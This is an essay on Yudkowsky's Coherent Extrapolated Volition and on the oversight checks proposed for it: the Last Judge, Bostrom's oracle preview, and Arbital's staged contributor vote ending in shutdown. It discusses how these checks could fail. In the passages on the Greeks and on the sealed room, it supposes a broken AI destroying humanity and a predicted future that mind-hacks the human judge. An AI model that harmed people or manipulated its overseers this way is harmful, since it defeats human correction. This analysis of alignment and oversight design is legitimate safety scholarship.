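# Should an aligned AI be able to shut down instead of carrying out humanity's extrapolated values?

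## Extrapolated volition and the fear of a horrible result

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do. It assumes that the builders already know how to align the AI, meaning they can make it reliably pursue the goal they intend. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, had weighed more arguments and understood themselves better. It would then act where those wants agree, rather than follow its builders' values or the wishes people voice today. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He later added a staged check, in which the builders' own extrapolated judgment can reject the result twice, after which the AI shuts down. The check addresses the fear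 that most of humanity might want something horrible, even after long reflection.

### From a wish to a volition

The simplest case in the 2004 paper has two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. The diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this but hands him box A does what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision. Fred's volition is box B, because he would pick it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating his volition means working out what this better-informed Fred would choose. Yudkowsky marks the difference with an asterisk, so Fred wants box A but wants* box B.

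In the diamond example, the person lacks only one fact, so more knowledge is enough. Harder cases need more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, lists more knowledge as one of three directions in which to extrapolate a person. The second is more consideration of arguments, which matters for a man who wants revenge on a rival family but would change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is more self-knowledge, which matters for a campaigner against green shoes who believes he acts from kindness but would change his mind if a printout of his emotions showed mostly bitterness towards the people who wear them. This last direction also includes some self-control, and Yudkowsky concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

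In a darker example from the 2004 paper, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Getting from Fred's decision to his volition takes a longer step than getting from box A to box B. Yudkowsky proposed a rough measure of such steps called "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. As distance grows, the AI should give less weight to an instruction to do something, but a warning against doing something should lose weight more slowly.

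### What "coherent" means, and whose wants count

Billions of extrapolated people will not want* all the same things, so the AI should act only on what they coherently want*. For example, nearly everyone might want* not to be killed by an AI that turns the world into paperclips, but people might disagree about pizza toppings however long they reflected. The AI should then prevent the paperclips and do nothing about the toppings. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a remark reproduced in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He uses "coherent" to tell the AI to act on the parts of people's volitions that cohere, without promising that their volitions will turn out coherent. If nothing cohered, not even the wish to survive, he would suspect that the method of extrapolation was badly chosen.

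Coherence also depends on how strongly people feel, unlike a majority vote. In the 2004 paper, a minor, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The later text borrows a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a kind of parliament in which each view has limited influence and much of it can go toward the decision that matters most to that view. Under this model, vegans would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world of superintelligent plenty, so a small group that strongly opposes it should prevail.

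In Yudkowsky's proposal, the extrapolation base, the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, is everyone now alive. He leaves out other mammals partly because including them could turn out to be an error that nobody could later undo. If humans would come to care about animals on reflection, their extrapolated volitions will include that concern anyway. But he notices that the builders could use the same argument to exclude the rest of humanity. They could say that including everyone else might be an error, and that if it were right, their own extrapolated volitions would arrange it. He still rejects extrapolating only the builders, because other living people can support the project, tolerate it or fight it, and "everyone alive" is the obvious line on which they could all settle without negotiation. Small children and isolated tribes can do none of this, but he includes them because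 ignoring powerless living people would be a "jerk" thing to do, because their relatives might object, and because including them keeps the line simple.

A critic in the Arbital discussion did not think it was obvious where to draw the line. One could weight people by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived, or count future generations, and each rule has supporters. The critic also argued that equal weights would be a poor way to prevent conflict, because they would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs. The reply cited two newly added sections, one on the problem of a selfish majority.

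### Why builders would bind themselves to it

Yudkowsky's first aim is to keep the programmers from fixing the future according to their own values. He asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their values directly, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have been stuck with those values. Present-day programmers have no better reason to think their own values need no further improvement. In the 2004 paper he calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

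Yudkowsky also wanted a method that rivals could accept before they knew the answer. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each refuse to build the other's figure into an AI, and neither would be happy with a compromise figure, but both could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence by sound rules of inference. CEV is meant to handle moral disagreement the same way. In the 2004 paper, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely fear ruining the future of Islam and who ask what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. Telling the American to "implement the Qur'an" would be useless, since he would ignore it. They need a rule that each side would want the other to follow, and Yudkowsky thinks each would end up telling the other to extrapolate everyone's volition.

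This agreement is easiest to reach before anyone has seen the output. Builders who promise to run CEV therefore do so without knowing what it will produce.

Yudkowsky no longer proposes CEV as a goal for the first powerful AI. Arbital describes it as a target that everyone in a project might accept for their second AI. The first should be a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that gets humanity out of immediate danger by carrying out some relatively simple task. CEV is much more demanding, because it gives the AI an open-ended mission without supervision and a goal whose terms ("know more", "extrapolate") already contain value judgments. In a 2023 note he went further, writing that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even given a long time to deliberate.

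### The selfish majority

Even if all the engineering works and the AI correctly computes what humanity wants*, the result could appal the people who built it. In 2004 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people were kind, or would become so on reflection. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting for their own misery, but they might well vote to let anyone who owns computing power do as they like with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". That rule would not harm the voters unless they cared about the victims. The majority might also rewrite the process to exclude the kind minority, or make the minority grow up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under his own design. He declined to rule it out by adding a bill of rights, because builders who adjust CEV until it gives the result they think is right have, in effect,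 taken over the world.

The Arbital version is harsher and more exact, but its date is somewhat uncertain. Arbital was an explanatory website of the mid-2010s, and the exchange with the critic shows that the section on the selfish majority was written after the rest of the entry, so the scenario comes at least a decade after the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky was still revising the entry in 2023, since the LessWrong copy of his *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists its last edit as 19 August of that year.

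In this version, 90% of extrapolated humanity would endorse a world where they have rights but may own and hurt artificial people. The builders, their funders and those who chose not to oppose the project belong to the other 10%. They neither want nor want* this future, so more reflection would not reconcile them to it. Any reasonable method of extrapolation gives the same answer, so the method is not at fault. Both the 90% and the earlier 20% are hypothetical. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that a majority would have no wish to be better people, but he described the intuition behind that opinion as "worthless reasoning".

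He chose the details so that every usual reason for deferring to humanity fails. Fairness, for example, was the main reason for including all living humans in the extrapolation base. But the people who suffer in this future do not yet exist when the AI extrapolates humanity's values, so their wishes are not counted, and the builders cannot be fair to the 90% without abandoning those future people.

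The builders might instead feel bound by the trust of those who let them proceed. The thought experiment stipulates that the 90% neither supported nor permitted the project, so the builders would not betray any supporter by refusing. This is the most artificial of the stipulations. Yudkowsky places one person, whom he names Evelyn, in the approving minority merely because she decides not to oppose the work. Most real people will never decide anything about an AI project, and it is debatable whether their inaction counts as permission. If it does, the majority also has a claim to the builders' good faith.

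CEV was attractive because it deferred to a wiser process, which normally means builders should distrust their own disgust at the result. An ancient Greek would also have been disgusted by a future without glorious deaths. That argument fails here because, under the asterisk, the builders' extrapolated selves still reject the outcome despite having the same knowledge and arguments as the 90%. From the builders' standpoint, the 90% have therefore reached a different answer but not a better one.

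The remaining protection is the one that coherence gives to strong minorities. It might have been enough in the 2004 scenario, where the 80% were indifferent to the torture of artificial minds and a fifth of humanity that cared intensely could perhaps have outweighed them. The later version rules this out by stipulating that the majority gains so much from being "God-Emperors" that even a parliament that weighs intensity would decide in their favor.

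Relying on intensity has a second problem, which Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV. A rule that gives passionate minorities more power also gives more power to cruel ones. Bostrom's original parliament assumes that if negotiations fail, a randomly chosen member rules alone. Suppose 1% of members sincerely prefer hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The random draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary member, which is worse than an empty universe at zero. The 99% would therefore give up almost anything to avoid the draw, and the 1% could take the whole future. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts this as sufficient reason not to start negotiations from that point.

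### Rotten by what standard?

The 2004 paper answers people who think the rest of humanity is rotten. Anyone who makes this complaint is comparing humanity with something nicer, and that nicer picture came out of a human brain. Yudkowsky says extrapolation works through the part of a person that looks at an ugly future and says "Yuck", not the part that imagines it. If compassion seems better than hatred, that too is a human judgment, and the AI can find it in the same place the speaker did, a human mind.

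This is a good reply to someone who wants to write kindness into the AI by hand, because it shows that the list of approved virtues would come from the same source. But the fact that the person complaining has this standard doesn't show that most people have it, or that it wins when they reflect. A slaveowner may have a normal capacity for disgust and never feel it at what he does to his slaves. Yudkowsky evidently saw this gap, since the question about the 20% comes almost immediately afterward.

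He was also hopeful because he thought hatreds would cancel out. Each side in Belfast or the Middle East hates the other, he argued, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, and wishes like theirs add up. The selfish majority is a difficult case for this argument because its members do not hate one another. They each want to treat beings who have no vote however they like, and those wishes add up just as well as Gandhi's.

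### Would reflection bring people together?

How seriously to take the 90% scenario depends on what reflection does to human values. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), the fullest recent treatment, is pessimistic about complete agreement. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants, the correct view may be so alien that people who learned it would not care to act on it. If there are none, people who start from different places are unlikely to arrive at the same highly specific values. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, in which those who care about the good, though a minority, bargain for it. They warn that threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains.

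Their standard is high, though. MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, asks whether future decision-makers would avoid all major moral mistakes. People could fall well short of that and still agree that nobody may torture artificial minds. Pessimism about reaching the best future is therefore only weak evidence that the result would be horrible.

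Other writers doubt that there is anything for reflection to converge on. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) rejects the view that disagreements come from bias and missing information and that a deeper, coherent set of values can be discovered. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that moral cultures rest on a shared human core. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the inconsistency of human values is useful because it lets people adapt to circumstances that no intelligence could have predicted, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to remove it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is milder and only declines to assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint.

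If these writers are right, unanimity of any kind is less likely, including among a selfish 90%. But that may not make artificial people much safer. An AI that acts only on what coheres would seem bound to treat a deep split over their status like a disagreement over pizza toppings, and so not interfere with their owners.

One response is to set limits that do not depend on anyone's actual or extrapolated wants. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down" and adds minimum requirements of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. These requirements fit Yudkowsky's scenario poorly, since owning artificial people is legal there and an honest, competent, law-abiding AI could administer the arrangement without violating them.

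*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) offers a more hopeful result. It proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to gain from refining its values if this takes reasonable effort. It also proves that such refinement can turn a conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both gain. So people don't need to agree on values to stop fighting. However, these gains go to the parties to the bargain, and the artificial people in the scenario are not among them.

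In April 2026, Habryka, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* that almost any individual's extrapolated values would produce a fairly good world, and certainly a better one than an AI with inhuman values would. He argues that dictators are cruel mostly to stay in power, and would have no use for cruelty once secure. He does not claim that different people's extrapolated values would converge. Another of his arguments applies directly to the slaveowners. The ideal cow for meat production is a mass of muscle and fat cells with no mind, and in the same way the ideal servant or admirer, designed from scratch, would probably lack whatever makes suffering possible.

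Commenters challenged this point. One replied that some people enjoy terrorising others and that for them the suffering "would be the whole point", so a servant who could not suffer would not satisfy them. The same commenter thought a wish to see some group in hell might outlive the religious belief that produced it. Habryka granted that such minds can exist but held that they are rare, and put his confidence in Putin's case at over 90%.

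We can only guess how rare. In the discussion of a reply to him from May, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one reader supposed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and perhaps 10% of those who reach great power. Both figures are far below 90%. But the selfish majority only has to enjoy its position and not much mind how it harms others, and the number of sadists is little evidence of how common that attitude is.

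In another exchange there, two readers debated whether reflection leads to a single result. Someone who dislikes beer can train himself to like it and be glad he did, or never try and not miss it. Both outcomes are stable, and one reader wondered whether good and evil might be acquired tastes in the same way. The other thought that tastes rest on beliefs about what a thing will give us, so full knowledge would remove the accidental ones. If the first reader is right, the share of humanity that ends up kind depends partly on the order in which the AI presents the arguments, and "any reasonable extrapolation" may not lead to a single result.

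None of this is based on measurement, but Habryka suggested a survey to find out whether people would, on reflection, prefer to keep believing false things. He said that if many would, his own case would be harder to make.

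## Earlier ways to stop the process: orderly shutdown and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal predates the staged check, but it already had three ways to stop the process before it changed anything. The AI could halt because it could not work out what humanity wants*, or because humanity turned out not to want* the process at all. A living person, whom he called the Last Judge, could also look at the predicted result and reject it. Of the three, only the Last Judge could address the problem of the selfish majority.

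### When the AI cannot tell what people want*

The 2004 paper has two measures of how chaotic a volition is. "Spread" is unpredictability, such as a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can compute. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone complains about having no banana but would not want one if he got it. When spread and muddle together grow too large, the AI should leave the question open instead of guessing, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

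Under this rule, the AI stops when it judges that its own uncertainty is too great. The rule catches failures of prediction. Suppose, as some people believe, that human moral judgment depends on something in the brain that no computer can imitate. Yudkowsky expects that the AI would then keep failing to predict people's judgments and would give up early, before doing any harm.

He would let the AI search a little before it gives up. It could vary how far it extrapolates people and choose between two orders for the steps, as long as it looks only for coherence and settles for a version that is good enough. If that fails, it should conclude that humanity does not want* anything in the relevant sense. He keeps the search this small because he thinks an AI should never force an answer out of a method that has failed to give one. If the search succeeds, a Last Judge should still check that the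 answer makes sense.

A selfish majority need not be chaotic. In Yudkowsky's example of a prediction that might be good enough to act on, the AI is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. In the scenario that worried him, 80% of humanity was on the wrong side. If the proposition is that people may do as they like with the minds inside their computers, a confident estimate of about 80% would allow the AI to go ahead.

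The AI has to predict what humans would think without simulating them in such detail that the simulation becomes a person. Yudkowsky worried that this restriction could bias the extrapolation, or block it on particular moral questions, such as what makes a simulation sentient. The future of the slaveowners depends on a very similar question. If the AI could not predict what people would conclude about sentience, it might have to leave the matter open. But this protection would be accidental, and it would disappear if the majority did not care whether their slaves were sentient.

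### When humanity does not want* the process

The AI may also extrapolate humanity successfully and find that people do not want* it to act on their extrapolated wishes. For example, they might object to any machine without an immortal soul predicting what they want. If extrapolated humanity decides against the AI in this way, Yudkowsky would have it replace itself with something people do want*, or else carry out an orderly shutdown.

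He saw this as part of the design rather than an added safety clause, since the AI is supposed to work out what humanity would want it to do, and "stop" is one possible answer. He contrasted this with proposals to give an AI a short list of moral principles, whose proponents rarely asked what would happen if they got the list wrong. He also wrote that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now", meaning that CEV would look ahead for practices that seem normal now but that people would later regard as crimes, as happened with slavery.

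This can catch serious mistakes by the programmers, but only if enough of extrapolated humanity would regret them. It would fail in the case of the slaveowning 90%, because they would regret nothing and their victims have no vote.

Yudkowsky's first version of the rules, which stood for two days in 2004, gave a minority something close to a veto. It was easier to block agreement than to create it, and preventing a narrowly defined outcome took less consensus than bringing one about. He then changed his mind and left the change visible in the paper. He argued that if every new rule had to be a compromise, humanity could hardly ever escape from the programmers' first attempt, so a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the process entirely. He moved the earlier rules to a list of things that humanity might later choose for itself. This makes it easier to correct the programmers,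 but also easier for a selfish majority to remove the minority's protection.

### A living person with an off switch

One reader was uncomfortable that a majority could vote away a right that ought to hold whatever anyone thinks of it. Yudkowsky replied that the AI can learn about such a right only from people who believe in it, so if most extrapolated people don't, the nonbelievers might win. He would not add the right by hand, for the reasons he gave against a bill of rights. He wrote, "The most one can do is appoint a Last Judge with an off switch."

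The Last Judge would be someone "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness". Before the AI acts irrevocably, this person looks at the predicted outcome and returns a 1 or a 0. In Yudkowsky's terms, the judge has an off switch but no steering wheel, because the answer carries at most one bit of information. If the predicted future included slavery, the judge could not ask for the same future without it.

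The judge always looks at the result, while the other two stops wait for the AI to report a problem. The judge can also reject a result that the AI computed correctly. Yudkowsky discusses the idea when asking what to do if the process works "as designed, but not as planned", which describes the selfish majority well.

He was not sure the project would need a human judge. One of his safety rules was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. By that rule, the AI should be significantly better than its programmers at checking whether an AI works sensibly before anyone sets it irrevocably in motion. By then, a good theory of AI safety might show that a human check was unnecessary. That is plausible for catching bugs. But an AI that only checks whether it extrapolated everyone correctly will find nothing wrong with the slaveowners' future, so someone has to object to the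 content of the answer.

Yudkowsky also gave an example of how hard the judge's job could be. He argued that nothing in a six-month-old baby's mind aims at becoming an adult, and that this goal comes from genes and parents. If an AI extrapolated each baby's wishes separately, it might turn babies into strange and very intelligent infants who never grow into anything we would recognise as human. A future civilisation might decide that babies have a right to this. The judge would see the weeping parents, read the philosophers' justifications, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky did not expect this future, but said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

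### The Greeks who look and the Greeks who don't

Any check of this kind creates a moral hazard, because the builders may be tempted to replace the result with one they like better. Arbital's example is two groups of ancient Greeks who build CEV.

The first group looks at the result before running it. The AI has worked perfectly, but they are horrified to see a future in which nobody dies gloriously in battle. If they replace the result with their own values, they do what CEV was supposed to prevent.

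The other Greeks know about this temptation and refuse on principle to look. But their program has a flaw that appears only when a superintelligence runs it, and their world becomes paperclips.

Neither group is being stupid, since before looking they cannot tell whether their AI works but will offend them, or is broken and will kill them. Looking would let them find faults and train the system better, or at least confirm that nothing has gone horribly wrong, but it would also give them the chance to meddle.

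Greeks who can edit the result after seeing it will edit the battles back in. If they can only reject it, they lose a good future for now but don't lock in a bad one, and their grandchildren may care less about battle. Allowing only a yes or no therefore removes much of the moral hazard, but not all of it. Builders who can keep rejecting results until they see one they like are still choosing the future, so Yudkowsky also limited the number of tries.

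He would also tell the imaginary al-Qaeda programmers to surround a Last Judge with safeguards, if they turn out to need one. He would rather they went on imagining Islam triumphant than discover that everyone ends up an atheist, so that they are not tempted to interfere. By his own test, he must take the same advice and not check whether everyone ends up a Muslim.

Nick Bostrom later considered the same problem in more detail. He imagined first building an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and asking it what a second AI would do if it carried out humanity's CEV. He saw an obvious benefit in being able to scrap the code and try again if the oracle predicted a ruined future. He also thought it would be crazy to run the code if even a superintelligence could predict nothing about what it would do.

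People other than the builders might also misbehave after a preview. Rival factions that backed CEV because each expected to be proved right may fight the result once they know it. A project's sponsors might lose their nerve if they saw every sacrifice that morality required of them. And people who can adjust every detail may create a future too closely fitted to their present tastes, with little room for surprise or growth.

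Bostrom still concluded that it would be prudent to look at the outcome. He suggested giving the reviewer a simple veto, without the power to fine-tune it. The veto could be used only a few times before the builders abandoned the project. This is close to the Last Judge, which he cites.

His conclusion seems right where the danger is a broken AI, because an undetected flaw could kill everyone, while a sponsor who backs out may cost the project its money. It is less clearly right where the AI works and the reviewer merely dislikes what people have become. A veto would then discard a good outcome, and the reviewer may never find out that it was good.

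### How much is horror worth as evidence?

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines showing Americans of 1800 the America of 2000. None of them would be ready for *The Matrix* or the dancers on MTV. Abolitionists would be glad to see slavery gone, while others would be appalled that the federal government had forced abolition on every state. But he thinks most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was such a good idea if it led to that.

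He expects us to react the same way to whatever comes after superintelligence. People might abolish private property, or upload everybody into computers whether they like it or not. He thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us "no matter how good things get", precisely because things will get better.

If he is right, the judge's horror alone is very weak evidence that the future is a ruined one. Suppose a good future would horrify 95 out of 100 judges, and a ruined one would horrify all 100. A judge who thought the two equally likely and then felt horror should put the chance of ruin at about 51%. So the judge has to consider what is horrifying about the future and how people came to accept it.

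CEV itself suggests one way to do this. Arbital notes that "not every change is an improvement", since a civilisation left alone for a thousand years might accidentally bliss itself out while modifying its own brains. The test in CEV is whether better knowledge, argument or self-understanding brought the change about, and a judge could apply the same test to whatever looks horrifying.

The American of 1800 does badly on this test because much of his disgust at interracial marriage rests on false beliefs about black people, and would weaken if he knew more. An objection to paperclips clearly passes, because no argument persuaded anyone to accept them and there is nobody left to persuade. The Greeks are harder to assess. Their love of glorious death may depend on mistakes about the gods or about what death is like, or they may simply value it when we do not. If they simply value it, a Greek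 judge could hear the whole history of how people stopped caring about glory and reasonably see it as a decline.

It also matters whether the judge can follow the reasons. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to an extrapolated volition he did not understand, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so. This seems a sensible standard for a judge, but it would still reject some good futures, since the American of 1800 probably could not have followed every step to the year 2000 in an afternoon.

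Suppose the judge sees the slaveowners' future. Humanity could have come to accept it in two very different ways. People may have discovered that the artificial servants feel nothing, in which case the judge is making a factual mistake, like the American of 1800. Or the servants may suffer and their owners may not mind, although a picture of this future could look identical to a picture of the first.

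The judge needs a lot of information to tell them apart. Bostrom's oracle would supply pictures of the future, biographies of randomly selected people, and statistics on how many sentient beings there are and on their average, highest and lowest well-being. The figure for lowest well-being should immediately reveal the slaves. The oracle could also point out things the judge had not thought to ask about.

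The oracle's report will include these beings only if the oracle counts them as sentient. If the builders have given it the wrong idea of sentience, the report will leave out the beings who matter most, and the judge will see only happy people and their advanced machines. More generally, an AI that has slightly misunderstood human values cannot identify which parts of the future people would object to, so it cannot identify what to show them. A very detailed preview could also cause the suffering it warns about, because an accurate enough simulation of someone in torment might itself be someone in torment.

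### One bit leaves the room

In Arbital's more exact version, a single judge looks at the output and gives the mechanism a 1 for "proceed" or a 0 for "stop". If the answer is 0, no other information may reach the programmers. One suggested way to ensure this is to put the judge, a volunteer, in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

Sealing the room is drastic, but it keeps the programmers from steering the outcome toward the result they want. If the judge could walk out after saying no and tell them what was wrong, they could adjust the design until it produced a future they preferred. With the room sealed, they learn only that the judge refused, not whether the judge saw paperclips or a world without glorious deaths.

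The programmers also cannot fix the bug, because they can't tell whether there was a real problem or the judge simply hated a correct result. Part of the original reason for looking was to train the system better, and a sealed room prevents that.

The explosives also affect the judge's decision. A judge who must die to say no will not refuse over a matter of taste, which may be useful, though the Greeks are again an exception because they would see the death as glorious. The incentive is much worse with a selfish majority. In a paperclip future, the judge dies anyway and loses little by refusing. In the slaveowners' future, humans have rights and live like God-Emperors, so the judge, who is human, must choose between that life and dying for people who do not exist yet. A brave judge would still refuse, but the pressure to say yes is greatest in the case where nothing else can stop the AI.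 Another way of isolating the judge might avoid this, if it kept the secret equally well.

Looking may itself be dangerous. Arbital warns that the internals of a CEV algorithm could contain "directly mind-hacking cognitive hazards", meaning things that damage or change a person's thinking just by being seen. These could arise without anyone trying to deceive the judge, because the algorithm is predicting a world of minds far beyond ours, which could contain images or arguments that an ordinary human brain cannot handle.

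A sealed room protects the programmers from such material if the judge answers 0, but it does not protect the judge or the answer. If something in the simulated future changes the judge's mind by some means other than reasons, the resulting 1 looks like any other. Showing the judge less would reduce this risk, but the judge needs the biographies, statistics and long explanations to tell a moral catastrophe from an unfamiliar kind of progress, and each of these could also change the judge's mind in this way.

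The later staged procedure avoids the room because no living person looks at the result. Instead, the AI works out how the project's contributors would vote on it after extrapolation. By then they would know what the judge has to be told, and they would no longer feel any horror that came from ignorance.

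## The procedure in order: two proposals, two votes and a shutdown

In the staged check, the AI first works out what all living people want*. It then predicts whether the people who made the project possible could tolerate the result. If it predicts they could not, it builds a second proposal by a stricter rule and predicts their verdict on that. If it predicts a second refusal, it shuts down. Arbital offers this as "one possible approach" for builders who don't want to take over the world or tempt themselves by looking at the output.

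| Step | Input | What the AI does | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All living humans | Extrapolates them and finds what they coherently want* | Everyone-CEV, the first proposal |
| 2 | Everyone-CEV and the project's contributors | Extrapolates the contributors and takes their verdict | Yes: the AI runs Everyone-CEV and the procedure ends. No: it goes to step 3 |
| 3 | All living humans again | Extrapolates them without the parts that would ignore others if they held unchecked power | Fallback-CEV, the second proposal |
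| 4 | Fallback-CEV and the contributors | Takes the contributors' verdict again | Yes: the AI runs Fallback-CEV and the procedure ends. No: it goes to step 5 |
| 5 | Two refusals | Shuts down safely (the Fail option) | Neither proposal runs, and the builders rethink or follow a plan they agreed on earlier |

Everyone-CEV is ordinary CEV, except that the AI computes it as though nobody would check the result. The verdicts in steps 2 and 4 come from Contributor-CEV, the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project. In principle, the AI could use Contributor-CEV to work out what the contributors would do with the whole future, but it uses it only to get a yes or a no. After a no, the AI makes a new extrapolation from all living humans rather than trimming the rejected future.

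The contributors decide only whether the result is "too horrible to be allowed". Arbital describes this as a judgment about "satisficing", which means accepting an option that is good enough without asking whether a better one exists.

The same procedure could include more proposals. Arbital considers having the AI begin with an Animal-CEV, which the contributors could reject if the animals turned out to want* something dreadful. Its reason against this is political, since other mammals can neither support the project nor fight it.

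### Three runs with invented numbers

Suppose a single number sums up the contributors' extrapolated judgment of each proposal, and a proposal passes if it scores at least 0. Arbital gives no numbers, and these only show how the steps fit together.

In the first run, Everyone-CEV is the slaveowners' future, which scores −50, so the AI builds Fallback-CEV instead of running it. Fallback-CEV leaves out the wish to own and hurt artificial people, along with any other wishes that would ignore others. The contributors find this second future a little dull but decent and score it +20, so the AI runs it. The AI never offers them a future of their own design, which they might have scored +80.

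The second run starts the same way, with Everyone-CEV scoring −50. Fallback-CEV then scores −5, perhaps because it forbids torture but still lets people delete an artificial companion who bores them. The AI shuts down because Fallback-CEV also falls short of the threshold, even though it scores 45 points higher than the first proposal. A procedure that picked the better of the two would run Fallback-CEV.

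The zero in these runs is the lowest value the contributors can tolerate, not the value of shutting down. With a fixed threshold, the procedure would reject the proposal at −5 even if shutting down led to a future worth −80, say because a careless rival then built a worse AI.

In the third run, Everyone-CEV scores +5. Most people in this future spend their lives in flattering simulations, science has stopped, and the contributors think it shallow, but nobody suffers and anyone may leave. The AI runs Everyone-CEV and never builds Fallback-CEV, which might have scored +60. The contributors have to accept much that they dislike. This is by design, because otherwise they could use their vote to get the future they prefer. A Greek contributor who missed the glorious deaths would have to let a peaceful future go ahead, unless he still found it intolerable after extrapolation.

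### How much each contributor's vote counts

Arbital suggests weighting contributors by how much they contributed. The measure could be how much they actually accomplished, how much they could rationally have been expected to accomplish, how much they did as a fraction of what they could have done, or some mix of the three.

These can give very different weights. Imagine a project with three contributors. A billionaire funded most of it but gave a tenth of what he could have. A programmer did a good part of the work and gave nine tenths of what she could. A researcher gave everything to an approach that looked very promising but produced almost nothing. Suppose the billionaire's extrapolated judgment gives a proposal +20, and the other two contributors' judgments each give it −10.

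| | Work done | Work expected | Share of what each could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's weight | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Programmer's weight | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Researcher's weight | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Weighted score | +8 | +2 | −8.5 |

The proposal passes on the first two measures and fails on the third, even though everyone's opinion of it stays the same. Weighting the three measures equally gives +0.5, so the proposal narrowly passes.

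Each measure also has its own problem. Counting work done rewards luck and money. Counting expected work gives the researcher more credit, but the AI must reconstruct what a reasonable person would have predicted years earlier. The last measure gives a larger share to a student who gives up every evening than to a billionaire who signs a cheque, and it depends on a guess about what each might have done instead. People could also exploit it by leaving a well-paid job and donating the same sum as before, which would raise their share without helping the project any more.

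The weights can determine the outcome of the vote, so the builders would have to fix them before anyone knows how the contributors would judge the proposals. If the builders could choose the weights afterwards, they would have some control over the result even without the power to amend it.

### Why contributors may vote but not amend

The contributors' extrapolated judgment is not allowed to make "any kind of detailed correction" to Everyone-CEV. If contributors could remove slavery, they could also go on to remove whatever they merely find vulgar, much as the Greeks would edit the battles back in. The restriction still looks wasteful in the first run, where removing slavery might be enough.

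In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky forbade programmers to tinker with a running CEV but let them refuse to run it. He was willing to leave the refusal to a Last Judge or to "a vote of the programming team". The team vote is the paper's closest equivalent to the contributors' vote.

He also measured the builders' influence in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally open possibilities, so a choice among three is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In 2004 he thought builders should have at least three tries at a good starting point, "three being the traditional number", and put their influence at about 1.6 bits. The staged check has three possible endings (Everyone-CEV, Fallback-CEV or shutdown), so the contributors' votes likewise carry at most about 1.6 bits. If the contributors could instead decide ten independent yes-or-no features of the future, they would be choosing among 1,024 futures, or ten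 bits.

The number of bits depends on how many options there are, not on how much they differ. A choice between a world with slaves and one without is a single bit, but it could matter more than a thousand choices about architecture. The limit on bits therefore stops contributors from fitting the future closely to their tastes, but their influence can still be large.

The check gives the contributors some of what they would have gained by extrapolating only themselves. Arbital offers it as a reply to builders who worry that other people's extrapolated volitions could contain "some spectacular horror". They can block the horror without making their own volitions the basis of the future.

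### Compared with a Last Judge

The builders would choose a Last Judge for good character, whereas the verdict in the staged check comes from a prediction about many people whose only qualification is that they helped. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses giving an off switch to an extrapolated person in general, and argues that the switch goes to whatever mind the builders' method of extrapolation happens to produce. The builders can interview a Last Judge before they hand over the switch, but they can't interview people who exist only as the AI's prediction.

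A Last Judge depends on a report, whereas the extrapolated contributors know everything the AI knows, including whatever it knows about the servants' suffering. But a Last Judge who saw paperclips would know that something had gone wrong even if the AI's whole method of extrapolation were broken. The staged check also relies on that method for its verdict.

When a Last Judge refuses, the programmers learn only that the answer was 0. The staged check has no sealed room. Anyone who knows the procedure can infer that the contributors' extrapolated selves rejected Everyone-CEV if Fallback-CEV runs, and that both proposals failed if the AI shuts down. Arbital does not specify whether the AI may also explain why. An explanation would help the builders repair a real fault, but it would also bring back the temptation that the sealed room removes.

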